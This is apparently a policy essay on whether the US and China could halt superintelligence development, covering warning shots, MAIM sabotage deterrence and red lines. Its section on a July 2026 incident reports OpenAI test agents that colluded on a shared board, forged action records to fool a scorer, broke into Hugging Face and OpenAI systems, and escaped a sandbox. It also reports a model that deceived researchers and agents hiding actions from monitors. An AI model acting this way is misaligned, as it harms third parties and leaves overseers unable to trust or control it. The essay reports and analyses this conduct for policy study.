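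Mass unemployment could cause upheaval at home, as could a company or faction that gained enough power through AI to defy the government. The AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit, lists both among its reasons for delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look*. A halt would prevent future systems from making these problems worse. But it would do little about jobs that existing AI can do, because companies could keep using it. Taxes, retraining and limits on deployment would address unemployment more directly.

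Leaders who fear that a company will become too powerful can take it over or put officials inside it, which is simpler than agreeing a treaty. That would remove a domestic rival while keeping the technology, but it could worsen the international race because the other government would then face a state project. Government control would not solve the problem for a president who worried that a successor or a security agency might use superintelligence to seize power. That president might be safer if nobody had superintelligence, but few leaders expect their own security services to turn against them.

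### The July attack on Hugging Face

In 2026, the most detailed evidence about loss of control came from an accident at OpenAI. In July, the company was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its models could break into software. In each task, an AI agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI ran the agents in isolated virtual computers, called sandboxes, without many of the safeguards it uses in public products.

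Some of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Stuck agents found they could leave messages for one another in a shared service for installing software. Those 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks they discussed there.

Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened. Their METR report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

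Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how the test generated flags and could produce them themselves. But they had read that the scorer would also check whether an agent had used the intended flaw, so they looked for ways to fool it. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make that check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

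On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials left exposed on the internet. The next day, agents used previously unknown flaws to run commands on Hugging Face's servers, and by 12 July they had administrator-level access to several clusters of machines. On 13 July, agents began targeting OpenAI's internal network, and they eventually gained full control of a research cluster. An OpenAI security alert went off on 19 July, and the company began to shut down the tests.

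The attack meets only the first half of the definition of loss of control. The agents acted against OpenAI's intentions for more than a week, but OpenAI could still stop them once it noticed, and then quarantined the weights of the main model involved. The Council on Foreign Relations interview *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* says that OpenAI "effectively lost control of its technology", which is fair for the days before the alert. A superintelligence that behaved this way might not give its developer time to notice.

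Several details should worry a government. METR found that 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, and that over 90% of them joined it, although they acknowledged in their written reasoning that it was outside their task. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. About 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts METR examined contained forged records of what an agent had done. The forgeries that METR found were small tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer rather than people. Even so, a company that relies on such records to supervise its AI now has reason to doubt them.

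Other details suggest that ordinary precautions would have worked. OpenAI found that giving its models the setup and instructions used in ChatGPT could make them over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in these tests. It also estimates that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That system was not running on these tests. A leader who accepts these findings could reasonably ask for a law requiring monitoring and see no need for a treaty with China.

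A monitoring law helps only if somebody understands the warning and has the authority to act on it. An internal team at OpenAI saw signs of trouble in late May, when it noticed some forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board. The managers who handled a related outage in early July did not know what this meant, and they restarted the tests after repairs that cleared the old board.

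The repairs after July did not fully work. In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of its systems, and they found more previously unknown flaws. METR and Redwood separately found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the vulnerabilities affecting its public safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

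### More capable hackers and faster research

Governments got a different kind of evidence on 1 September, when OpenAI announced that its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, was its first to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attacks on such targets given only a general goal. In tests described in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and combined them to run commands on a computer when the browser opened a single file.

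This is mainly evidence about misuse. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that took part in the July attack. That is a large improvement, but about one request in 12 still got past the model's own refusals. OpenAI adds other filters and limits the most advanced cyber functions to selected users. A domestic law could require safeguards like these, but it would not cover a foreign open model with the same abilities.

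Chinese officials might read the same announcement as evidence of American power. An American company says it has software that can break into well-protected computers with little human direction, and that it decides who may use the full version. An intelligence agency in Beijing would probably conclude that the American government could use it too. China's natural response would be to build an equivalent, or at least better defences, which usually means more AI. A capability that makes both countries less safe can therefore make them less willing to cooperate.

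Astra looked better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on loss of control. OpenAI gave both models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and left security systems nearby as bait. Sol, running without its public safeguards, went after the bait in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. If more capable models kept getting better at staying within their instructions, the case for a halt would weaken. But OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it was worse at this than the company wanted. A government can't predict from one good result, on a test designed after the July attack, how later models will behave in situations that nobody thought to test.

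Automated AI research could affect all four risks by speeding everything up. Anthropic estimates that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from about 1% in March, according to Vlădescu (2026), in *Inteligența artificială își face urmași*. "Led" means that Claude did most of the work while a person supervised. To produce the estimate, Anthropic had Claude agents identify about 15,000 activities in its internal messages and documents and rate them on a six-level scale from no AI to full autonomy. The agents rated none of the activities fully autonomous. Because Claude was rating its own role, and a small task may count as much as a large one, the figure is better evidence of how work at Anthropic is changing than of how fast its models are improving.

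In a study published on 5 November, METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR had worked for 11 weeks with access to the company's confidential research. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It thought AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration but called that figure uncertain, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*.

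This is stronger evidence of acceleration than anyone had before, but it does not establish a sustained doubling. The interval includes values well below two, and the study covers one year at one company and uses that company's own version of Epoch's index. Anthropic staff who used its best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, a number METR got from informal polls and interviews. If that figure is even roughly right, most of the gain had not yet turned into faster progress. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training by itself. Ben Horowitz, a prominent technology investor, argues that four conditions for AI to build better successors remain unmet, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026).

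A government may care more about what happens next, however, and METR found no convincing evidence of bottlenecks that would slow progress over the following year. If developers in both countries sped up by a factor of 1.9 while China stayed seven months behind, that gap would represent about 13 months of progress at the old pace. The leader would have a larger advantage to exploit but less time to check each new model before using it to build another. The follower would have more reason to fear defeat. Faster research therefore strengthens the arguments for both racing and halting, and each government's response will depend on whether it already feared its rival or the technology more.

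### How far the developers restrained themselves

After the July attack, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, including part of the work on Astra, and moved staff to security and safety. It delayed until 28 August its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error. Smaller training runs continued under stricter controls. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, eight days after publishing its account of the attack.

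OpenAI stopped again after the September escape, suspending reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It resumed on 1 October after patching the flaws its testers had found and cutting off the models' internet access.

OpenAI had also planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. It cancelled the launch after the model tried to deceive the company's researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. OpenAI described the problems more mildly, saying the model was not as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" and at telling users what it had done, according to Bloomberg's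 *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

These decisions show that a company can stop a major training run, restart it later and give up a valuable product without collapsing. The pauses probably cost OpenAI a good deal of money, and the company says they delayed its research. But the two pauses lasted 25 days in total, about an eighth of the average American lead over China. An American developer can stop for that long, but not for years, without much fear that a Chinese one will overtake it.

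These pauses were also for repairs, so that OpenAI could continue training more safely. The company decided for itself when the repairs were good enough, then built more capable models. On 17 November, less than two months after shelving the previous release, it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it rated Critical in cybersecurity. Astra was also OpenAI's first public model with a "High" rating for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026).

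Competition continued while OpenAI was making repairs. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished one training run in August or September and another in September or October. Anthropic would probably have trained those models even without OpenAI's difficulties, but any company that pauses has to expect that its rivals may continue. OpenAI, for its part, released GPT-6.2 Astra days before Anthropic's planned stock market debut. Commercial pressure of this kind may explain why both companies' leaders wanted the whole industry to slow down together.

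Voluntary restraint can reduce the chance that a known fault causes another accident, and it gives officials evidence that stopping is technically possible. But it offers a rival state very little assurance. China could not check what OpenAI had paused, and OpenAI had promised to pause only until it was satisfied with its own safeguards.

### Would a warning shot produce a halt?

Many people who want a halt expect governments to agree to one after a serious accident. They call such an accident a warning shot, meaning an event that does limited harm but convinces people that much greater harm is possible. OpenAI used the term for the July attack.

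Governments often tighten safety rules after disasters, which gives some support to the idea that an AI accident could prompt a halt. But *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, an essay that supports an immediate halt, finds it quite plausible that no accident will have that effect. It argues that the event would have to happen early enough to allow a response, shock people, be clearly connected to AI, and turn people against further development. A workable policy would also have to be ready. The essay points out that COVID-19 caused between 15 million and 35 million extra deaths, yet governments have done surprisingly little to prepare for another pandemic.

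Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, makes the related argument in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* that people recognise a warning only if they already understand the danger and know what to do about it. She imagines an AI system that kills several thousand intensive-care patients. Hospitals blame power cuts or bad software updates, some people suspect murder, and most of the public has lost interest by the time investigators find the cause. She therefore thinks campaigners have to do most of their work before such an accident.

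The July attack partly tests these claims, starting with attribution. Hugging Face detected the attack and could tell that an autonomous AI agent was responsible, but not whose it was. The public learned that it was OpenAI's five days later, because OpenAI disclosed it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive accepted that OpenAI had meant no harm, but a government might be less understanding. If American AI agents had broken into a Chinese state bank, Chinese officials would have had to decide whether to believe that nobody had ordered the attack. A loss-of-control accident that crosses a border could look like an act of war, which would make an agreement harder to reach.

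A pandemic would be even harder to attribute to AI. Scientists have not settled where COVID-19 came from, and a pathogen designed with AI might carry no sign of AI's involvement. The company whose model helped the attacker might not have kept the conversation, or might prefer to hide it.

The second condition is that people broadly agree on what the event means. They largely agree on the basic facts of the July attack, thanks to OpenAI's disclosures and METR's investigation. But the scope that METR and OpenAI agreed on for the investigation left out three questions on which the choice between a monitoring law and a halt depends: whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the company's repairs would work. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, although METR said it noted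 any important removals in the report.

People with access to the same reports disagreed much more about the implications. OpenAI concluded that the industry needed better safeguards and should slow down when safeguards fell behind. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argued in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slowing down would not reduce the danger of extinction and that only a worldwide ban would. Trump dismissed the warnings of catastrophe as a "hoax". According to The Week, the magazine National Review suspected that the leading companies wanted regulation to protect their own position.

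The third condition, an available remedy, was only partly met. By September, legislators in Britain and the United States had proposed bills to ban superintelligence, and an American senator had proposed requiring a "kill switch" in AI models. These were mostly domestic measures, although the British bill would also require the government to seek an international agreement. The American and Chinese governments had no draft treaty that they had already discussed and could quickly sign. Officials in a crisis tend to use the policies they have ready, which in this case were rules for companies.

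The timing also supports Elmore's view. The companies disclosed the attack in July, and OpenAI and METR published their detailed reports in late August, but alarm peaked in September, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone. His post drew more than 172 million views, The Week reports, and within days the heads of the largest AI companies were calling for a slower pace. The attack made his warning more concrete, but it took someone inside the industry to tell the public what the attack might mean.

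The shock led to two pauses and several bills, and it brought the idea of slowing down into ordinary politics, but it did not produce a halt. A defender of the warning-shot thesis can fairly answer that the July attack killed nobody and that most people noticed no disruption. Common Dreams' *'Don't Wait, Regulate'* quotes the view that, judging by history, nothing will happen "until the AI starts killing people".

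Even a deadly accident might not make a government prefer a halt. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* cites a study in which sceptics about AI risk considered a series of accidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion in damage. They expected to raise their estimate of the danger only from 0.10% to 0.25%, which is still far below the threshold of roughly one in three in Gan's example. People are not always good at predicting how a disaster would affect them, and leaders answer to frightened voters as well as to their own estimates. But the study suggests that sceptics and believers could see the same disaster and still disagree widely about the danger.

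An accident large enough to persuade everyone may also come too late. One that killed 100,000 people might require an AI that could copy itself and survive outside its developer's control, and by then governments might be unable to stop the AI or recover from the damage.

A shock could also speed up military programmes. Armed forces have found AI useful. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* reports that in the American military's Maven system, image-recognition models made targeting ten times faster, and language models then made it another five times faster. Ukraine's General Staff credits robots with cutting its casualties by up to 30%. A defence ministry that saw hundreds of agents work together to break into a company in two days might well want agents that could do the same to an enemy. Public evidence from 2026 does not show that the July attack had this effect, though any such decision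 would probably be secret. But when Trump and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, resisted new restrictions in September, both cited competition with China.

A warning shot is most likely to support a mutual halt if it frightens both governments and they trust the same evidence about what went wrong. The records of the July attack belong to OpenAI. Without a joint investigation, Chinese officials would have to rely on an American company's account of why its own agents attacked someone, just when they had good reason to wonder what else those agents could do.

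## Deterring a superintelligence project by threatening sabotage

An agreed halt requires both governments to be willing, and an accident may frighten only one of them. Deterrence could still restrain the other, because a state that neither fears AI nor wants to cooperate may hold back if it expects a rival to sabotage its project before it produces any benefit.

### How Mutual Assured AI Malfunction is supposed to work

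Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, now at Meta. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, starts with a state that sees a rival trying to become dominant. The clearest such attempt would be to fully automate AI research, which they call an intelligence recursion.

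The state then judges the outcome intolerable whichever way the project goes. The rival can dominate everyone else if it keeps control of its superintelligence, and everyone is in danger if it loses control. Promises from the rival would not help. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) points out that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia.

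One state threatens to disable its rival's superintelligence project. If the rival carries on, the state starts with covert interference and can escalate to open cyberattacks, then to strikes on data centres, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. A rival that foresees this does not pursue superintelligence. Since each side can do the same to the other, both hold back.

Hendrycks and his colleagues think this arrangement would need active upkeep. They want governments to tell each other which projects would provoke sabotage, and to agree on graduated responses so that a small attack does not set off a large war. They also want data centres built far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. In their view, governments should avoid fortifying their AI projects so heavily that a rival thinks they are preparing to break away, and should eventually let each other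 inspect the projects.

They also claim that something like MAIM already exists. Frontier AI depends on enormous buildings that give off too much heat to be easily hidden underground, on companies with poor security, and on supply chains that a powerful state could block for months or years. Spying on these projects and preparing to disrupt them is ordinary work for intelligence agencies, so Hendrycks and Khoja expect the agencies to do it whether or not anyone adopts MAIM as a doctrine.

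That shows that states could sabotage each other's projects, but deterrence also requires each state to expect sabotage from its rival. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett and Scher work, asked in April 2025 why there were still no visible threats or sabotage against AI progress, apart from export controls. A year later there was still little sign of them. Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research institute RAND, finds that neither government seems to think in these terms. American officials assume they are ahead and will stay there, while most Chinese experts expect a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Either government could have made a threat in private, but on the public evidence, MAIM in 2026 is still a forecast and a proposal rather than a description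 of how the two governments act.

### Where the nuclear comparison holds

The name is a deliberate reference to mutual assured destruction, though the two kinds of deterrence differ in important ways. Under mutual assured destruction, the United States and the Soviet Union each knew that a nuclear attack would bring devastating retaliation.

| | Mutual assured destruction | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers action | A nuclear attack | A rival's progress towards superintelligence, before any attack |
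| What the response destroys | Cities, armed forces and much of the country | The AI project first, and other things if the conflict escalates |
| Whether the side under attack can still retaliate | Yes, with weapons that survive the first strike | Yes, with nearly all its forces, because sabotage leaves them intact |
| How clear the red line is | Very clear | Unclear, because research advances by degrees |

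Mazarr objects that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on both sides knowing that neither could win by striking first. MAIM instead keeps both sides permanently ready to strike first.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference but deny that it is a flaw. They compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, which aims to stop a weapon from existing. They argue that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, because a state acts before its rival attacks. They say it also doesn't depend on anyone knowing who carried out the sabotage, because a developer who expects to lose the project has reason to hold back regardless of who is responsible. They also ask less of MAIM than people ask of nuclear deterrence, since it has to last only for some years, until states can check on each other more reliably.

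The comparison with Iran leaves out retaliation. Iran had no nuclear weapons, but the United States and China both do. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Leaders in Beijing might decide against sabotaging an American project because they would rather risk American domination than nuclear war. Retaliation therefore still matters in MAIM, but the threat of it protects the AI project from the state that wants to stop it.

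Anonymous sabotage also undermines the ladder of responses, which is supposed to warn the rival, because a warning is of little use if the rival doesn't know who sent it or why. A company whose training run fails may blame a software fault or the wrong people. If, during a crisis, a Chinese laboratory's own agents took over a research cluster, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, Chinese officials could easily mistake it for the first step in an American campaign.

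### How reliable sabotage would have to be

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr made the best-known case against MAIM in a 2025 commentary for RAND. They argued that the threat is not credible, because neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. They also doubted that even a credible threat would work, because a state would lose its project whether it gave it up or had it sabotaged, so it might as well try. If it finished before the attack, it might be able to prevent the attack altogether.

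Gan's payoffs can put a rough number on this, although he did not use them for the purpose. In his prisoner's dilemma, a state gets 2.5 from a mutual pause and 3.2 from advancing alone. Suppose it tries to advance alone, and its rival, which has paused, permanently destroys the project. The state then gets 1.9, the same as from a mutual pause except that it bears the 0.8 cost of development instead of the 0.2 cost of pausing. The attempt has a lower expected payoff than a mutual pause only if sabotage works more than 54% of the time. If the two costs were equal, a failed attempt would leave the state no worse off than a pause, so it would make the attempt unless sabotage was certain to succeed. The RAND argument is therefore right about a government that does not mind wasting the money, but weaker if the government does mind.

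The size of the prize matters even more. When strategic control is worth 10 instead of 4, Gan's formulas give 5.2 for a mutual pause, 8.0 for advancing alone and 4.6 for a failed attempt. Sabotage then has to work more than 82% of the time to deter an attempt, and this threshold approaches 100% as the prize grows. A similar objection, called the "Jackpot Jinx", is that threatening sabotage doesn't produce a stable equilibrium, a situation in which neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. Nuclear deterrence is stable in this sense because whoever launches first is sure to be ruined. Sabotage only delays or damages a project, while superintelligence might bring unlimited benefits, so racing always looks better than restraint, and attacking a racing rival looks better than waiting.

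An unlimited prize, however, would justify any gamble, including one that risked near-certain nuclear retaliation, and governments don't behave like that. Leaders often prefer to avoid a probable loss even when the possible gain is very large. If the prize is finite, sabotage deters once it is reliable enough. The objection does show that the reliability needed rises with a government's hopes for superintelligence, so deterrence is hardest against the leaders with the highest hopes, who are also the ones everyone most wants to deter.

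Evidence on the reliability of sabotage is thin and mostly discouraging. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) cites Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. Although Stuxnet is famous as a success, it probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI developers watch their training runs closely and can restore an earlier copy of a model if something goes wrong. In the essay's war games, the American and Chinese teams often secretly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both but never stopped either. War games are weak evidence because the referees decide what sabotage can do, but no better evidence is public.

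A delay could still help China a lot. An attack that delayed American developers by seven months, their average lead, might remove the advantage that China feared without ending the American project. The United States would then have its own reason to slow China down. *Superintelligence Strategy* would count that as a partial success. *Against racing to AGI* argues more generally that mutual deterrence, unlike a race, slows a state's own development along with its rival's.

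If sabotage cannot keep a rival from superintelligence, a state can also threaten to damage things the rival values more than its AI project. In Gan's example, additional damage worth 2 would cut the reliability that sabotage needs from 54% to about 21%. But strategists generally think threats of punishment are more likely to lead to escalation than attempts to make an action fail, and here the target would be a nuclear power.

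Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a rival determined to go ahead. The rival would have to spend money and time protecting its project, and if the heaviest threats applied to the most dangerous methods, such as a recursion, it might choose safer ones. A rival that fortified its data centres and refused to talk would also reveal its intentions. This is a reasonable defence of making threats, but it falls short of claiming that threats would prevent superintelligence. It is also awkward because a government whose rival has revealed its intentions, and can resist everything short of a missile strike, would have to choose between launching one and accepting defeat.

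### Red lines

MIRI argues that deterrence must meet seven conditions. The state being deterred must be unable to get what it wants without crossing the red line, its rival must be able to see when it crosses, and both must know where the line is. The rival must be able and willing to carry out its threat. The threatened harm must outweigh the gain from crossing, and the prospect of harm must influence the deterred state's decisions. MIRI criticizes MAIM on most of these conditions, especially the first three.

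Hendrycks has given thousands of AIs doing fully automated research as an example of a red line. MIRI thinks this line comes far too late, because a project could stay within it and still be close to a decisive weapon. A project could also approach the line in small steps. When Claude led an estimated 26% of Anthropic's research in August 2026, China had no obvious reason to act. It would have no obvious reason at 50% or 80% either, and by the time the work needed no human supervision, recursive self-improvement would already have begun.

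An earlier line based on capability has a different problem, which is that a foreign government would have to judge a model's abilities from outside. Even developers often can't predict what a new model will be able to do, and its abilities can grow after training as people find better ways to use it. A model that is better at programming is also usually better at AI research, whatever its makers intended.

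Hendrycks and Khoja offer two replies to these objections. First, most projections put the time from the start of a recursion to superintelligence at months or years, which is long enough for a rival to notice and respond. Second, a red line can deter without being precise. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. The exact threshold is unknown, and nobody has tested it by taking down the American power grid. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, adds that Russia does not know exactly which intrusion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but would probably be bolder if it knew that none would.

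In both examples, though, only the response is uncertain. Everyone would know if the power went out or an aircraft crossed the border, but the other side may not know that a recursion has happened. Vagueness about the response can make a rival cautious, but it doesn't help a government find out what the rival is doing.

Hendrycks and his colleagues also expect threats to make verification easier, since a state that fears sabotage might accept inspections to avoid it. MIRI considers this circular, because the threatening state needs a believable threat to get inspections and needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. It could avoid this problem by threatening facilities it can already see, such as chip factories or large data centres, but these may have nothing to do with superintelligence.

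MIRI would set the red line earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Both are much easier to observe and stop. But states would give up a good deal of useful AI, and a line that early would forbid most of what a halt would.

### Deciding on an ambiguous signal

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold considers what happens when governments can see only part of a rival's progress. (Hendrycks edits AI Frontiers, which also published his reply.) Chips and data centres are poor guides to progress, because a better algorithm can substitute for them. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company, surprised officials in Washington with a model that had needed far less computing power than its American competitors. Progress may come in bursts too fast for spies to follow, and dozens of laboratories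 are harder to watch than one. Spying is also ambiguous, because an agent checking on a rival's progress may well be stealing the rival's work.

In his example, American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips. China may be making a bid for superintelligence, or it may be about to launch a national cloud computing service. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 out of every 1,000 large build-ups are bids, and that the pattern the analysts look for appears in 80% of bids and 20% of innocent build-ups. Among 1,000 build-ups, they would see it in 40 bids and 190 innocent ones, so a build-up that shows the pattern has only about a 17% chance of being a bid, even though the test is right 80% of the time.

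Suppose an attack would do the United States 20 units of harm, through retaliation and the risk of war, and a successful Chinese bid would do it 100. If sabotage always worked, an attack would make sense only when the chance of a real bid was above 20%, so at 17% the United States should wait. If sabotage worked half the time, the threshold would be 40%. But if officials thought a successful bid would do 200 units of harm, the threshold with perfect sabotage would fall to 10%, and they would attack despite an 83% chance that the target was a cloud service.

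The analysts could make fewer errors of one kind by accepting more of the other. The table below gives invented results for three red lines. Weak signs are enough under an early red line, while a late one requires strong signs.

| Red line | Bids detected | Bids missed | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 48 | 2 | 380 | 11% |
| Middle | 40 | 10 | 190 | 17% |
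| Late | 25 | 25 | 38 | 40% |

Officials will prefer the early line if they most fear missing a bid, or the late line if they most fear an unnecessary war. The late line misses half the bids and leaves less time to stop those it detects. With the early line, nearly nine in ten alarms are false, so a government that attacked after every alarm would soon be at war because it had mistaken cloud computing for a bid.

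Automated research makes this worse, because it can run in data centres that already exist. A company could move its chips from serving customers to running AI researchers, and the building would look much the same from a satellite. If a bid no longer needed a new stockpile, the pattern might appear in only 30% of bids. With the middle red line, the analysts would then detect 15 bids and miss 35. They would still raise 190 false alarms, so the chance that an alarm was real would fall to 7%. If the pattern appeared in only 20% of bids, as often as in innocent build-ups, it would not help the analysts tell the two apart.

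Better intelligence from inside the laboratories could restore the signal, but it would have to be very good. METR needed 11 weeks of inside access to estimate Anthropic's rate of progress, and OpenAI's own staff took more than a week to notice what their agents were doing in July.

Arnold worries that this could set off a spiral in which each side knows the other might attack by mistake, and so has a reason to strike first when a crisis starts. The RAND commentary raised the same concern about a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

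Hendrycks and Khoja answer that bad information would make any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They argue that a state that could not see its rival's progress might attack early even without a written doctrine, and that talks about red lines can only help. They are right that rejecting MAIM would not remove the danger. But a government could hold those talks without threatening sabotage. Once a government adopts preventive sabotage as policy, its armed forces have to prepare for it, and its rival has to treat those preparations as the possible start of an attack.

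### Whether threats lead to a halt or to a war

Delaney puts the chance that events follow the MAIM pattern at about 25%. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States builds superintelligence alone. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it will use sabotage to delay American development by at least six months, and if that happens, a 60% chance that the United States will back down. He describes the 25% as the chance of a delay of six months or more, but his first two estimates put that chance at 42%, and 25% is the chance that the United States also backs down. The other 17 percentage points cover the most dangerous cases, in which China carries out the sabotage and the United States keeps going. All three estimates are personal judgments.

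A country other than China might attack first. Russia has little hope of catching up in AI, so it would lose less from a conflict that damaged everyone's data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja think a state in that position might choose a preventive war if it could neither disrupt its rivals' projects nor steal their models. A bargain between Washington and Beijing would not remove this risk unless Moscow believed both sides were keeping to it.

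Two other RAND proposals would make attacks less tempting by making them less effective. Mazarr wants both governments to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and wants the United States to protect, disperse and conceal its own. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience to prevent conflict without holding back American technology. Mazarr's case depends on his belief that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, unevenly across fields, so that no single moment gives one side total power. That would make preventive sabotage a dangerous response to a threat that will not come. But if he is wrong, his policy would protect the project that leads to disaster.

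The two approaches are hard to combine because MAIM needs data centres that a rival can see and damage, while resilience requires hiding and fortifying them. Each step towards resilience makes minor sabotage less useful without removing the motive for it, and *Against racing to AGI* warns that deterrence would become dangerously unstable if missiles were the only threat left. Concealment would also make a later halt harder, because inspectors would have more places to search.

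Deterrence is a poor substitute for a halt because it leaves both countries working as close to the red line as they dare, under pressure from companies that want to go further. It also does nothing to prevent an accident just short of the line. Barnett and Scher think a regime of threatened sabotage could come about by default and might lead governments to restrain their own companies. But it would be stable only if each side could see what the other was doing and stop it. Automated research makes that work harder to see, and better defences make it harder to stop.

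Threats could more plausibly help bring about a halt. A government that thinks it can win has little reason to negotiate. If it believes its rival can keep delaying its project, racing becomes expensive and perhaps futile, and an agreement looks better. Hendrycks and Khoja think that states will not rush to build inspection systems without such pressure. That is reasonable, but pressure can also have the opposite effect. Wildeford and Delaney describe an American strategy of fortifying data centres, hiding progress and threatening massive retaliation, which would keep outright victory possible. They call it risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines. An American president who feared looking weak might well prefer this strategy to a bargain made under threat.

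In a crisis, threats probably make war more likely. In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Andreas Kluth applies an image from the economist and nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling to the AI race. Two enemies stand in a room full of petrol, each holding matches. Neither can believably threaten to burn them both, but each can behave in ways that make a fire more likely and hope that the other gives in. The MAIM ladder works in much the same way. Its lower steps do limited damage, and much of their deterrent effect comes from fear of what might follow.

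How the target responds to sabotage may depend on what the saboteur does with its own project. If China disrupted American research while continuing its own, Americans would see an attempt to win the race and would probably retaliate. If China stopped its own work and let the United States verify this, an American government could give way and still be safe. This second policy already contains most of a halt. It would also need a line that both governments can recognise before either crosses it, which MAIM lacks.

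## What a halt would stop, and for how long

Governments would have to agree on such a line in advance and describe it in terms an inspector could check. Two groups have published detailed proposals. Researchers at MIRI would stop the training of more capable general models, possibly for decades. The AI Futures Project would let capability rise under supervision until AI matched the best human experts, stop there in 2035, and start again in 2040. The best-known public appeals are much less specific, and few ask for a halt.

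### A ban on the last step, or a slower pace

In October 2025, tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on its development. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and kept under control, and until the public strongly supported building it (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025).

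A ban on building superintelligence would stop the last step of development. Nobody knows which training run would produce superintelligence, so a company could sincerely support the ban and keep building larger models until one of them turned out to be superintelligent. To enforce the ban, a government would have to forbid an earlier step that is easier to recognise.

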